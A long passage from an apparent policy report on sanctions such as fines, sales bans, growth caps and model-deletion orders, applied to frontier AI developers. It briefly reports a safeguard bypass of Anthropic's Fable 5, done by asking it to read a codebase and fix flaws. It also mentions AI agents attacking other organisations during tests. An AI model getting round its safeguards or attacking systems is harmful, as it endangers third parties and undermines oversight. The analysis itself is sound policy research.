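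The settlement included a new 20-year order. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new product, set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and let an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. The company says it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy by early 2025. It would have spent some of this anyway, but complying with the order may well have cost more than the penalty.

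The visible changes at Facebook closely match the terms of the order, so they are hard to attribute to the $5 billion penalty. The penalty may still have mattered by showing that breaking an FTC order was expensive. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it did not change the financial incentives behind the violations. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order too, based partly on gaps the outside assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta disputed this, but the assessor had still given the FTC evidence that it would have struggled to get otherwise.

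### Privacy fines in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce it, and the Irish authority handles many of the largest cases because so many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It imposed the largest known fine so far, €1.2 billion, on Meta in May 2023. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025.

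The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it, and ordered the company to suspend the transfers within about five months. Before that deadline, the EU approved a new data agreement with Washington that made such transfers lawful, so Meta never had to stop. The violation ended mainly because governments changed the law, not because of the fine or the order.

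A dispute over Meta's advertising is a better test. In January 2023, Ireland fined Meta €390 million for making targeted advertising a condition of using Facebook and Instagram, and gave it three months to comply. Meta changed its legal justification and kept targeting users. That July, the EU's highest court cast doubt on the new justification, and Norway's regulator banned the practice. From August, Norway fined Meta 1 million kroner (about $100,000) a day for ignoring the ban, and in October European regulators extended the ban to the European Economic Area. In November, Meta began asking users to consent to targeted advertising or pay for a version without ads.

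The Norwegian penalties were trivial for Meta, which took in more than $300 million a day. The company gave in when it was running out of legal grounds for continuing and faced a ban across its whole European market. The earlier €390 million fine had led Meta to change its legal argument but do little else.

### Competition and content rules for platforms

Two newer EU laws cover the largest platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires them to treat rivals fairly, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to deal with illegal content and other risks, with fines of up to 6%. The European Commission enforces both laws against the largest companies, and it also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

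| Company | Fine | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (DMA) | €500 million, April 2025 | Changed its app store terms at the 60-day deadline, then appealed |
| Meta (DMA) | €200 million, April 2025 | Undertook in December 2025 to offer users less personalised advertising |
| X (DSA) | €120 million, December 2025 | Went to court, but also submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026 |
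| Temu (DSA) | €200 million, May 2026 | Submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026 |
| AliExpress (DSA) | €550 million, July 2026 | Had made commitments in June 2025; called the fine disproportionate |
| Google (DMA) | €890 million, July 2026 | Had begun testing changes before the fine; said it might go to court |

The fine on Meta concerned the choice between consent and payment that it had introduced in 2023 in response to an earlier violation. The fines on Apple and Meta were each about 0.15% of the company's yearly turnover, too little to explain why either changed a profitable business.

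The orders that came with the fines are a more likely explanation. Rao (2026) reported in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine* that Google had 60 days to comply with the July 2026 decision or face further penalties. Under the DMA, these can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Christoph notes that 3% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so its turnover is above €300 billion. The daily penalty could therefore exceed €41 million, and at that rate the penalties would exceed the original €890 million fine after about three weeks.

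The European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services, such as shopping and hotels, in search results, and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). The Commission also praised Google's progress and indicated that daily penalties were unlikely. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the company was having to remove search features that Europeans love, so the rules were evidently changing its product.

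The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. Google responded by selling some of the display space to rival shopping services, which continued to complain that they were losing out. In 2026, the Commission fined Google again, under a different law, for how it displayed shopping results. A company may change only what an order covers and keep the underlying advantage.

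X, Elon Musk's social network, shows how slowly an order can work. The European Commission investigated for two years before it fined X for using blue checkmarks that falsely suggested X had verified accounts, and for making its advertising and data hard to examine. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* reports that Musk responded by closing the Commission's advertising account, although the Commission had stopped buying advertisements on X two years earlier.

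The decision gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to address the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's plan in mid-July 2026, seven months after the fine. The plan should help researchers monitor the risks X poses, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised researchers free access to public data and faster decisions on their applications.

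The Commission accepted the plan even though the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found it inadequate overall, as MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports. X then had six more months to carry it out. An outside auditor will check the work, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Even if X meets the new deadline, more than three years will have passed since the investigation began.

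The online marketplace Temu was fined for assessing its risks badly, so its case is the closest to the AI Act's duties. Its plan has five measures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu will tailor its risk analysis to its own platform, measure whether its safeguards reduce illegal listings, and examine whether its recommendations spread such listings. It had four months to produce an interim assessment. Temu would not have learned from a fine alone what an adequate risk assessment looks like. An AI developer that has neglected a risk such as loss of control would need similar instructions, and the Commission would need staff able to write them.

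### Appeals and unpaid fines

Large companies can dispute a fine for years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's highest court ruled against most of the Commission's case in 2024. The Commission fined Google a record €4.34 billion in 2018 for tying its search engine to Android phones. A lower court reduced the fine slightly, and the highest court had upheld the reduced fine by July 2026, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

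How much a company gains by delaying payment of a fine depends on who holds the money during the appeal. A company that appeals a European Commission fine must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it can't simply keep the money and invest it. The same rules should apply to fines under the AI Act. If the company wins, it gets its payment back, and the appeal has cost it mainly legal fees.

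Ireland's privacy regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and an appeal postpones that. According to figures in the Irish press, the regulator had imposed just over €4 billion in fines by the end of 2025 but had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%. Most of the rest is delayed rather than lost, but a manager deciding whether to break the rules this year might give little weight to a fine that could fall due after they have left the company.

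A foreign company with no staff or assets in the country can refuse to pay. Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The French, Italian, Greek and Dutch privacy authorities have fined it more than €90 million in total. It has no office in the EU, argues that EU law doesn't apply to it, and is not known to have paid any of the fines. In 2025 Britain's online safety regulator fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued the regulator in an American court.

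A company that needs access to a country's market is less able to refuse to pay that country's fines. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to violating sanctions and paid almost $9 billion, because a bank its size can hardly operate without access to dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices and many European customers, so they are more like BNP Paribas than Clearview. European regulators would find it much harder to enforce a fine against a developer that lets anyone download its model weights for free and sells nothing in Europe.

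### Pressure from the company's home government

Governments often defend their own companies. Before BNP Paribas settled, the French president, François Hollande, complained to Barack Obama that the expected penalty was disproportionate, but the bank still had to pay. British officials may have had more success with HSBC. In 2012 George Osborne, the finance minister, warned his American counterparts that prosecuting the bank could damage financial stability. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded in a 2016 report that British intervention had influenced the decision not to prosecute, and that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges.

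The United States now puts similar pressure on the EU. The White House called the 2025 fines on Apple and Meta "economic extortion". In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to annul its €120 million fine, and accused the Commission of trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, and that the Commission had plenty of evidence for the court.

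These threats have not stopped the fines. The Commission fined Google in July while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). A week later, as the EU prepared to enforce the AI Act, McNeil reported that the recent penalties on American technology companies had irritated President Trump (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, 2026).

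Pressure may have delayed and reduced the fines, though. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a €2.95 billion fine on Google's advertising business for several days, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared the effect on tariff negotiations. The €890 million fine of 2026 was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's turnover, though the law allows up to 10%. The Commission could have had ordinary reasons for restraint, such as Google's progress or the novelty of the law. But a developer estimating its fine for a violation of the AI Act should probably not assume the full 3%. A 0.3% fine would cost the company in the worked example $204 million, less than half of what it would gain by skipping the test, so skipping it would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught.

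### Changes made before any fine

Defenders of these laws argue that the total fines don't capture most of their effect. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X and other platforms within months of the DSA's duties taking effect, and imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings. He gives no figures for this, but there are examples.

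In March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could use people's group memberships to target them by sensitive traits such as religion or sexuality. LinkedIn removed that option in the EU within three months. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened a case over the risk of addiction and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them two days later, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back.

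Binding commitments can also spare regulators and companies a long dispute. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, partly over its advertising records. The same day, it closed a similar investigation of TikTok, which had agreed to improve its advertising records. The AI Act lets the Commission accept commitments in the same way.

Companies may have made these changes because they could be fined, so a law without sanctions might not have produced them. In the TikTok Lite case, TikTok also faced a threat to suspend the programme within days, and it lost little by dropping a feature it had only just introduced. A developer asked to hold back its most profitable model would have much more reason to fight.

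Punishing past conduct warns other companies, as the fines on paper mills did, but a company that expects the same fine whether or not it reforms early has less reason to hurry. According to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026), AliExpress complained that the amount did not reflect the improvements it had made. The fine covered conduct until at least June 2025, when the European Commission accepted the company's commitments on other parts of its systems and issued a preliminary finding that it was doing too little about illegal products. A visible discount would encourage companies to reform early, just as a discount for reporting a violation encourages them to report it.

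Changes that companies make because they expect enforcement can also fade. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, as the GDPR took effect. In the first week, the sites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. The first large fine, €50 million against Google in France, came only in January 2019, so website owners had seen very few penalties in the strict law's first seven months.

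## Orders that block sales or limit growth

A €390 million fine did little to change Meta's European advertising, but the company made changes in 2023 when it faced a ban across the whole market. A ban can cost a company more than any fine because the losses continue until it complies.

### What an order costs

The cost of an order to the company that receives it is roughly

daily lost profit × days to compliance

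The developer in the worked example takes in about $185 million a day. Suppose that its profit falls by half of any revenue it loses, since it no longer has to pay for the computing power to serve the customers it loses. The table applies the formula to three possible orders, with an assumed share of revenue lost under each. In the first, most customers switch to the developer's older models, so it loses only a fifth of its revenue.

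| Order | Lost profit per day | Days to cancel a $500 million gain | Days to match a 3% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the newest model worldwide | $18.5 million | 27 | 110 |
| Withdraw all models from a market with 30% of sales | $28 million | 18 | 74 |
| Withdraw all models worldwide | $92.5 million | 5 | 22 |

Under the first order, a developer saves $18.5 million for each day sooner it runs the missing test, so it has good reason to hire more testers. A developer that has already paid a fine saves nothing by running the test sooner. The daily loss under the order also grows with the company, without a legislature having to raise it.

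A short order does little to deter a developer from skipping a test, though. If the developer needs four weeks to run the test it skipped, the first order costs it $518 million, barely more than it gained by skipping. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost is only $130 million. Adding the order to a 3% fine lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from about 25% to about 20%. A regulator can make the order last longer by requiring the developer to fix whatever allowed it to skip the test and have an outsider confirm the fix. The formula also leaves out customers who move to a rival and never return.

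### The limit on Wells Fargo

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016 and then found other abuses. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered Wells Fargo to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the bank would not expand until it could do so safely, according to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025). The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that limit.

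To have the limit lifted, the bank had to make its board more effective, improve its company-wide compliance and risk programmes, and have an independent third party review the work, according to Wells Fargo (2025). The bank was to replace three directors by April 2018 and a fourth by the end of that year, according to the Federal Reserve's original announcement, cited in a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

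During 2018, Wells Fargo executives told investors to expect the limit to last into early 2019, but it lasted more than seven years. In 2020 the House committee's Democratic staff reported that the bank had sent regulators incomplete plans and had put its finances ahead of the repairs. The daily cost evidently did not hurry its managers much at first, perhaps because it started small. A limit on growth takes away only the growth a bank would otherwise have had, and Wells Fargo estimated that it would lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018, less than 2% of what it had earned the year before. Investors were more worried. On the first trading day after the order, the bank's shares fell by about 9% while the American market fell by about 4%, a difference worth about $16 billion.

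Bloomberg News estimated in August 2020 that the limit had cost Wells Fargo $4 billion in profit. By a rough calculation, the total may have reached about $33 billion by 2025. Bank of America's assets grew by about 47% while the limit was in force. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast, it would have had about $900 billion more in assets by the end. It earns roughly 1% a year on its assets, so its yearly profit would have been about $9 billion higher. If the yearly loss rose steadily from zero to that amount, it averaged $4.5 billion over 7.3 years, which gives the $33 billion total. By comparison, the bank's largest federal fines between 2016 and 2022 came to about $6 billion.

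The $33 billion estimate is probably too high. A bank with this reputation might not have kept up with its rivals, and extra deposits earned little while interest rates were near zero. But even half that amount would be almost three times the fines.

By 2024 Wells Fargo employed about 10,000 more people in risk and control than in 2018. The Federal Reserve's board voted unanimously on 30 May 2025 to lift the limit on the bank's growth, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had examined the bank's fixes and the outside reviews and made its own assessment. It kept the order's other provisions in force until the bank met their conditions too. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the bank's shares surged at the news.

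It is hard to say how much the limit itself reformed the bank, because regulators were also fining it and issuing other orders at the time. The Democrats' letter also lists later misconduct, including failing investment clients, for which the SEC fined the bank $35 million. Still, the limit let the Federal Reserve keep pressure on the bank for seven years without proving a new violation, which a single fine could not have done.

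The same kind of limit would hurt an AI developer much sooner. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a regulator held the example developer's sales flat through a quarter like that, the developer would be losing about $87 million of revenue a day by the end. At the same 50% margin, it would lose about $2 billion of profit over the quarter, nearly as much as the 3% fine. A regulator could impose such a limit by barring new customers, capping the developer's computing power, or blocking the release of its next model.

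### Stress tests and payouts to shareholders

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began testing each year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. If a bank failed the test, the Federal Reserve could stop it from raising its dividend or buying back its own shares. The bank kept its customers and its money, but its shareholders had to wait for higher payouts and could put pressure on the managers.

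In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five and buy back $6.4 billion of shares. Citigroup had enough capital to pass the stress test, but the Federal Reserve objected to how the bank estimated its possible losses. An AI auditor might similarly find that a model had passed its tests but that the tests were poor. Citigroup reportedly spent about $180 million preparing for the next stress test, which it passed in 2015.

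The sanction worked less well on the American arm of the Spanish bank Santander, which failed the test three years in a row. Its parent owned nearly all of it, so the money it couldn't pay out stayed within the group. In 2019, the Federal Reserve stopped failing most banks on such qualitative grounds. Since 2020, it has set each large bank's capital requirement partly from its test results, and limits on payouts tighten automatically as a bank falls further below the requirement.

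A ban on dividends would do little to an AI developer that pays none and needs new money from investors. The closest equivalent is probably a limit on its growth, because investors are paying for growth. Automatic limits might also work for AI developers. For example, a developer that missed its audit deadline could lose the right to release new models until it delivered the report, without a regulator having to start a case.

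### The European Union's powers over models

The European Commission has been able to keep general-purpose models off the market since 2 August 2026, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026).

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to tell whether it complies, or if the independent experts on the Commission's Scientific Panel warn of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or by other means. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

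If the Commission then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches copies that customers already have. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both by switching off access. A developer that has let people download the weights can stop offering them but can't get the copies back.

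The 3% maximum fine for ignoring one of these measures may be too small to make a developer keep a model off the market for long. If a fifth of the example developer's sales are in Europe, a European ban would cost it $18.5 million a day, so after 110 days obeying would have cost more than paying the maximum fine once. Open defiance is still unlikely, because the Commission could try to fine the developer again and European businesses would be reluctant to buy a banned model.

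### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, but it still took two frontier models off the market. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

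The letter did not specify the government's security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood the concern to be that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which rival models could also find. It also said that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account.

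The legal basis for the directive was most likely a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent these letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product.

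The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to MeriTalk, the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. When Fable 5 returned, it passed some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model.

Customers lost access to the two models for 19 days. Anthropic's revenue that quarter averaged about $127 million a day. If the order cut that by a tenth, which is only a guess, Anthropic lost about $240 million in sales, 240 times California's maximum fine for a first violation. The order also led to a change in the safeguards within three weeks, while the Commission took seven months to approve X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act.

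OpenAI also changed its plans at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. It received permission for a broad release in early July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's response resembles that of the paper mills that cut their pollution after regulators fined a neighbour, although it might have agreed to the request anyway.

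The government had not accused Anthropic of breaking a safety duty, so the order was not a sanction for breaking one. An executive order issued ten days earlier had even said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of models. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A developer can't be sure of complying with rules it hasn't seen, so the threat of another order may make it cautious without making it better at the tests that matter.

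### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have also made companies destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built from data it had unlawfully collected from children.

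The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to AI safety. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Rite Aid had to delete the system's images and the algorithms developed from them, and accept a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

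Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more. If the developer in the worked example needed 120 days to train a replacement for its newest model, it would lose about $2.2 billion in profit, plus the cost of the training. A court may hesitate to order deletion when a smaller remedy would do. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete any models. Deletion also makes little sense as a response to a skipped test, because the developer can still run the test, unless the test then shows that nobody can make the model safe.

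### Exclusion from government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy from a company. In November 2012, after BP pleaded guilty to crimes over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP agreed to have an independent auditor oversee its safety and ethics for five years. A government could likewise suspend an AI developer that refused an audit or broke its safety framework, and lift the suspension once the developer accepted similar oversight.

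Exclusion from government contracts would have a modest direct cost for the largest developers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic now. Exclusion costs more when it also covers sales to private companies that work for the government.

In February 2026 the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Anthropic challenged the designation, and in April the dispute was before two federal courts. The Pentagon can reasonably choose suppliers that accept its terms. But when it also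 discourages its contractors from buying, other developers learn that they can lose business by keeping a safety limit, which is the opposite of what they should learn from a safety sanction.

### Power to block training

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed extending the power beyond sales, so that the government could also stop developers from training a frontier model or using it internally if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wanted a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

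A ban on sales comes too late for some risks. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that attacked other organisations in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, so a ban on selling those models would have prevented none of the attacks. But a regulator that wants to block training has less evidence, because it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It would have to base its decision on the developer's earlier models, security and plans.

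In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, because recruits and customers favour careful companies. But he wants binding rules, since a single company that neglects safety can put the public at risk. A legal power to block sales would also protect a careful developer from losing customers to a rival that skips its tests. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain from this, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance.

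*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals from early December that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that failed federal standards. Most of that act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The third proposal is a revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer overrides stronger state laws.

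### Customers who depend on the model

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been using the withdrawn models. Software companies had built products on them, and security teams had used them to find flaws before attackers did. None of these users had done anything wrong, and most had no warning.

A limit on growth harms customers less than a block on sales, because existing customers keep the product. The Federal Reserve also loosened the Wells Fargo limit in April 2020, during the pandemic, when it stopped counting emergency loans to small businesses towards the limit but required the bank to give up its profit from them. An AI regulator could likewise stop a developer from taking new customers while letting it serve existing ones, or block only the dangerous capability. If an older model can do most of what customers need, they lose less when a new one is withdrawn, but the developer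 also loses less.

A limit on growth would not be enough for some dangers. If a model can help an existing user build a biological weapon, the regulator has to cut off that user as well, however much this inconveniences other users.

### Orders too drastic to use

A regulator gains little by threatening to switch off a popular model if the developer doubts it would do so. Suppose the example developer could face a four-week worldwide ban on all its models, at a cost of $2.6 billion, but thinks the chance of this is only 2%. The expected cost is $52 million. If it sees a 30% chance of a four-week ban on its newest model alone, the expected cost is $155 million. The milder threat is about three times as strong because the developer thinks the regulator is much more likely to carry it out.

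Regulators have limited another bank's growth since the Wells Fargo order, which Bloomberg called unprecedented. In October 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, capped the assets of TD Bank's American retail business at $434 billion after the bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing the problems, the regulator can make it shrink by up to 7%. TD therefore knows the next step in advance, and the regulator can take it without closing the bank.

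The EU's step-by-step powers could work the same way. A developer would take the later steps more seriously if the Commission said in advance how long it would wait before each one.

### Political use and review by courts

A company under a sales ban loses money every day whether or not the ban is lawful. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied at once and was back on the market after 19 days, sooner than most court cases would have ended. Just Security argued that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But a developer may make concessions rather than wait for a judge, so an official can get results from an order that would not survive a lawsuit.

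Critics of the June order suspected a political motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the resulting system as arbitrary and the order as a continuation of the government's feud with Anthropic. The secrecy makes this motive hard to confirm or rule out, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same for legitimate reasons. He worries more that a president could use the power to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or to give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute likewise warns that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including restrictions on speech.

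Published criteria would make this kind of abuse easier to spot. Anthropic's draft bill, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, would let the government block a model only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as California's law. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend the model.

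The June order would probably have failed under this procedure, if Anthropic's description of the evidence is accurate. The procedure would also make it harder to stop a model that really is dangerous. Evaluators can show that a model helps with an attack but rarely how much damage would follow, and a developer's lawyers would contest every estimate. If a judge took a month to decide, the order might come too late.

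Legislators could let officials restrict a model immediately but require them to justify the order soon afterwards. Conner recommends a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. If an emergency order expired after, say, ten days unless a judge renewed it, a mistaken or vindictive order against the example developer's newest model would cost the developer $185 million in profit. The threat of that loss would still give officials a lot of leverage, and an official could try to issue a second order when the first ran out, so the law would also need to require new evidence for each order.

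## Penalties for executives and duties to investors

Fines and sales bans cost a company's shareholders money, but the executive who ordered an early release may keep their bonus. For example, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX. Its board had removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He forfeited some share awards but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

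Suppose an executive at the developer in the worked example owns 0.1% of the company and will receive a $10 million bonus for meeting a launch date. Skipping the test adds $500,000 to the value of the executive's shares, while a 25% chance of a $2.04 billion fine reduces their expected value by $510,000. The expected fine roughly cancels the gain for shareholders, but the executive still has an expected gain of almost $10 million because of the bonus.

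The AI safety laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not make executives personally liable for a developer's violations. The Illinois and New York laws define a "person" to include an individual, so an individual could in theory count as a frontier developer. But the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and an executive is not the developer. The lead auditor must sign the Illinois audit report to certify its results, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but the state cannot fine an executive who misled that auditor. Personal liability has to come from older laws on banking, securities and company directors.

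### Taking back pay

A clawback lets a company recover compensation it has already paid. Taking back only the $10 million bonus is a form of disgorgement and has the same weakness. With a 25% chance of detection, the executive still expects to keep $7.5 million. To remove the temptation, the company would have to put $40 million at risk. Banks can do this by deferring pay, so that several years of bonuses are still unpaid when misconduct is discovered.

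Wells Fargo's board eventually took back or cancelled about $69 million of the pay of its chief executive, John Stumpf, over the fake accounts. The board began doing so a week after senators berated him at a public hearing, and a board under less pressure might have done nothing.

American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on accounts that later proved wrong, even if the executive was not at fault. This rule would not apply to a skipped safety test, because skipping a test does not make the accounts wrong.

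Studies of companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily suggest that executives adapt to them. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that these companies had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. In a 2015 study, they found that managers had switched from manipulating the accounts to boosting profits by other means, such as cutting research spending. The total amount of earnings management did not fall. An AI executive who could lose pay for skipping a named test might similarly do less of the safety work that the framework does not mention.

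Deferral also raises a bank's pay costs, because managers value delayed pay less and the bank has to offer more of it to get the same effort. In a 2022 theoretical paper, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp showed that moderate deferral requirements can make managers more careful, but that very strict ones have the opposite effect because the bank responds by weakening its incentives for care. British regulators cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years in 2025, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

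### Naming the responsible manager

In a large company, each manager can plausibly blame another. Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in March 2016, requires a firm to record which senior manager is responsible for each area. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had first put the burden of proof on the manager, but a law of May 2016 moved it to the regulators.

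One case under the regime closely resembles a premature AI release. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not properly checked whether a key supplier was ready. The fine was small and came five years after the failure, but the regulator did not have to prove that he had lied or intended harm.

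In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this. Regulators have fined few people under the regime, which could mean either that managers behave better or that cases are hard to prove.

### Signing the accounts

Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must sign each quarterly and annual report and certify that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement. Knowingly signing a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the signer acted wilfully.

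Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial on a charge of certifying false financial reports. The company had inflated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Signing a report makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew it was false.

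Investors seem to have learned little from the first certifications of company accounts by executives. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no unusual movement in share prices, whether or not companies certified. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found small share-price gains for bank holding companies, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to check.

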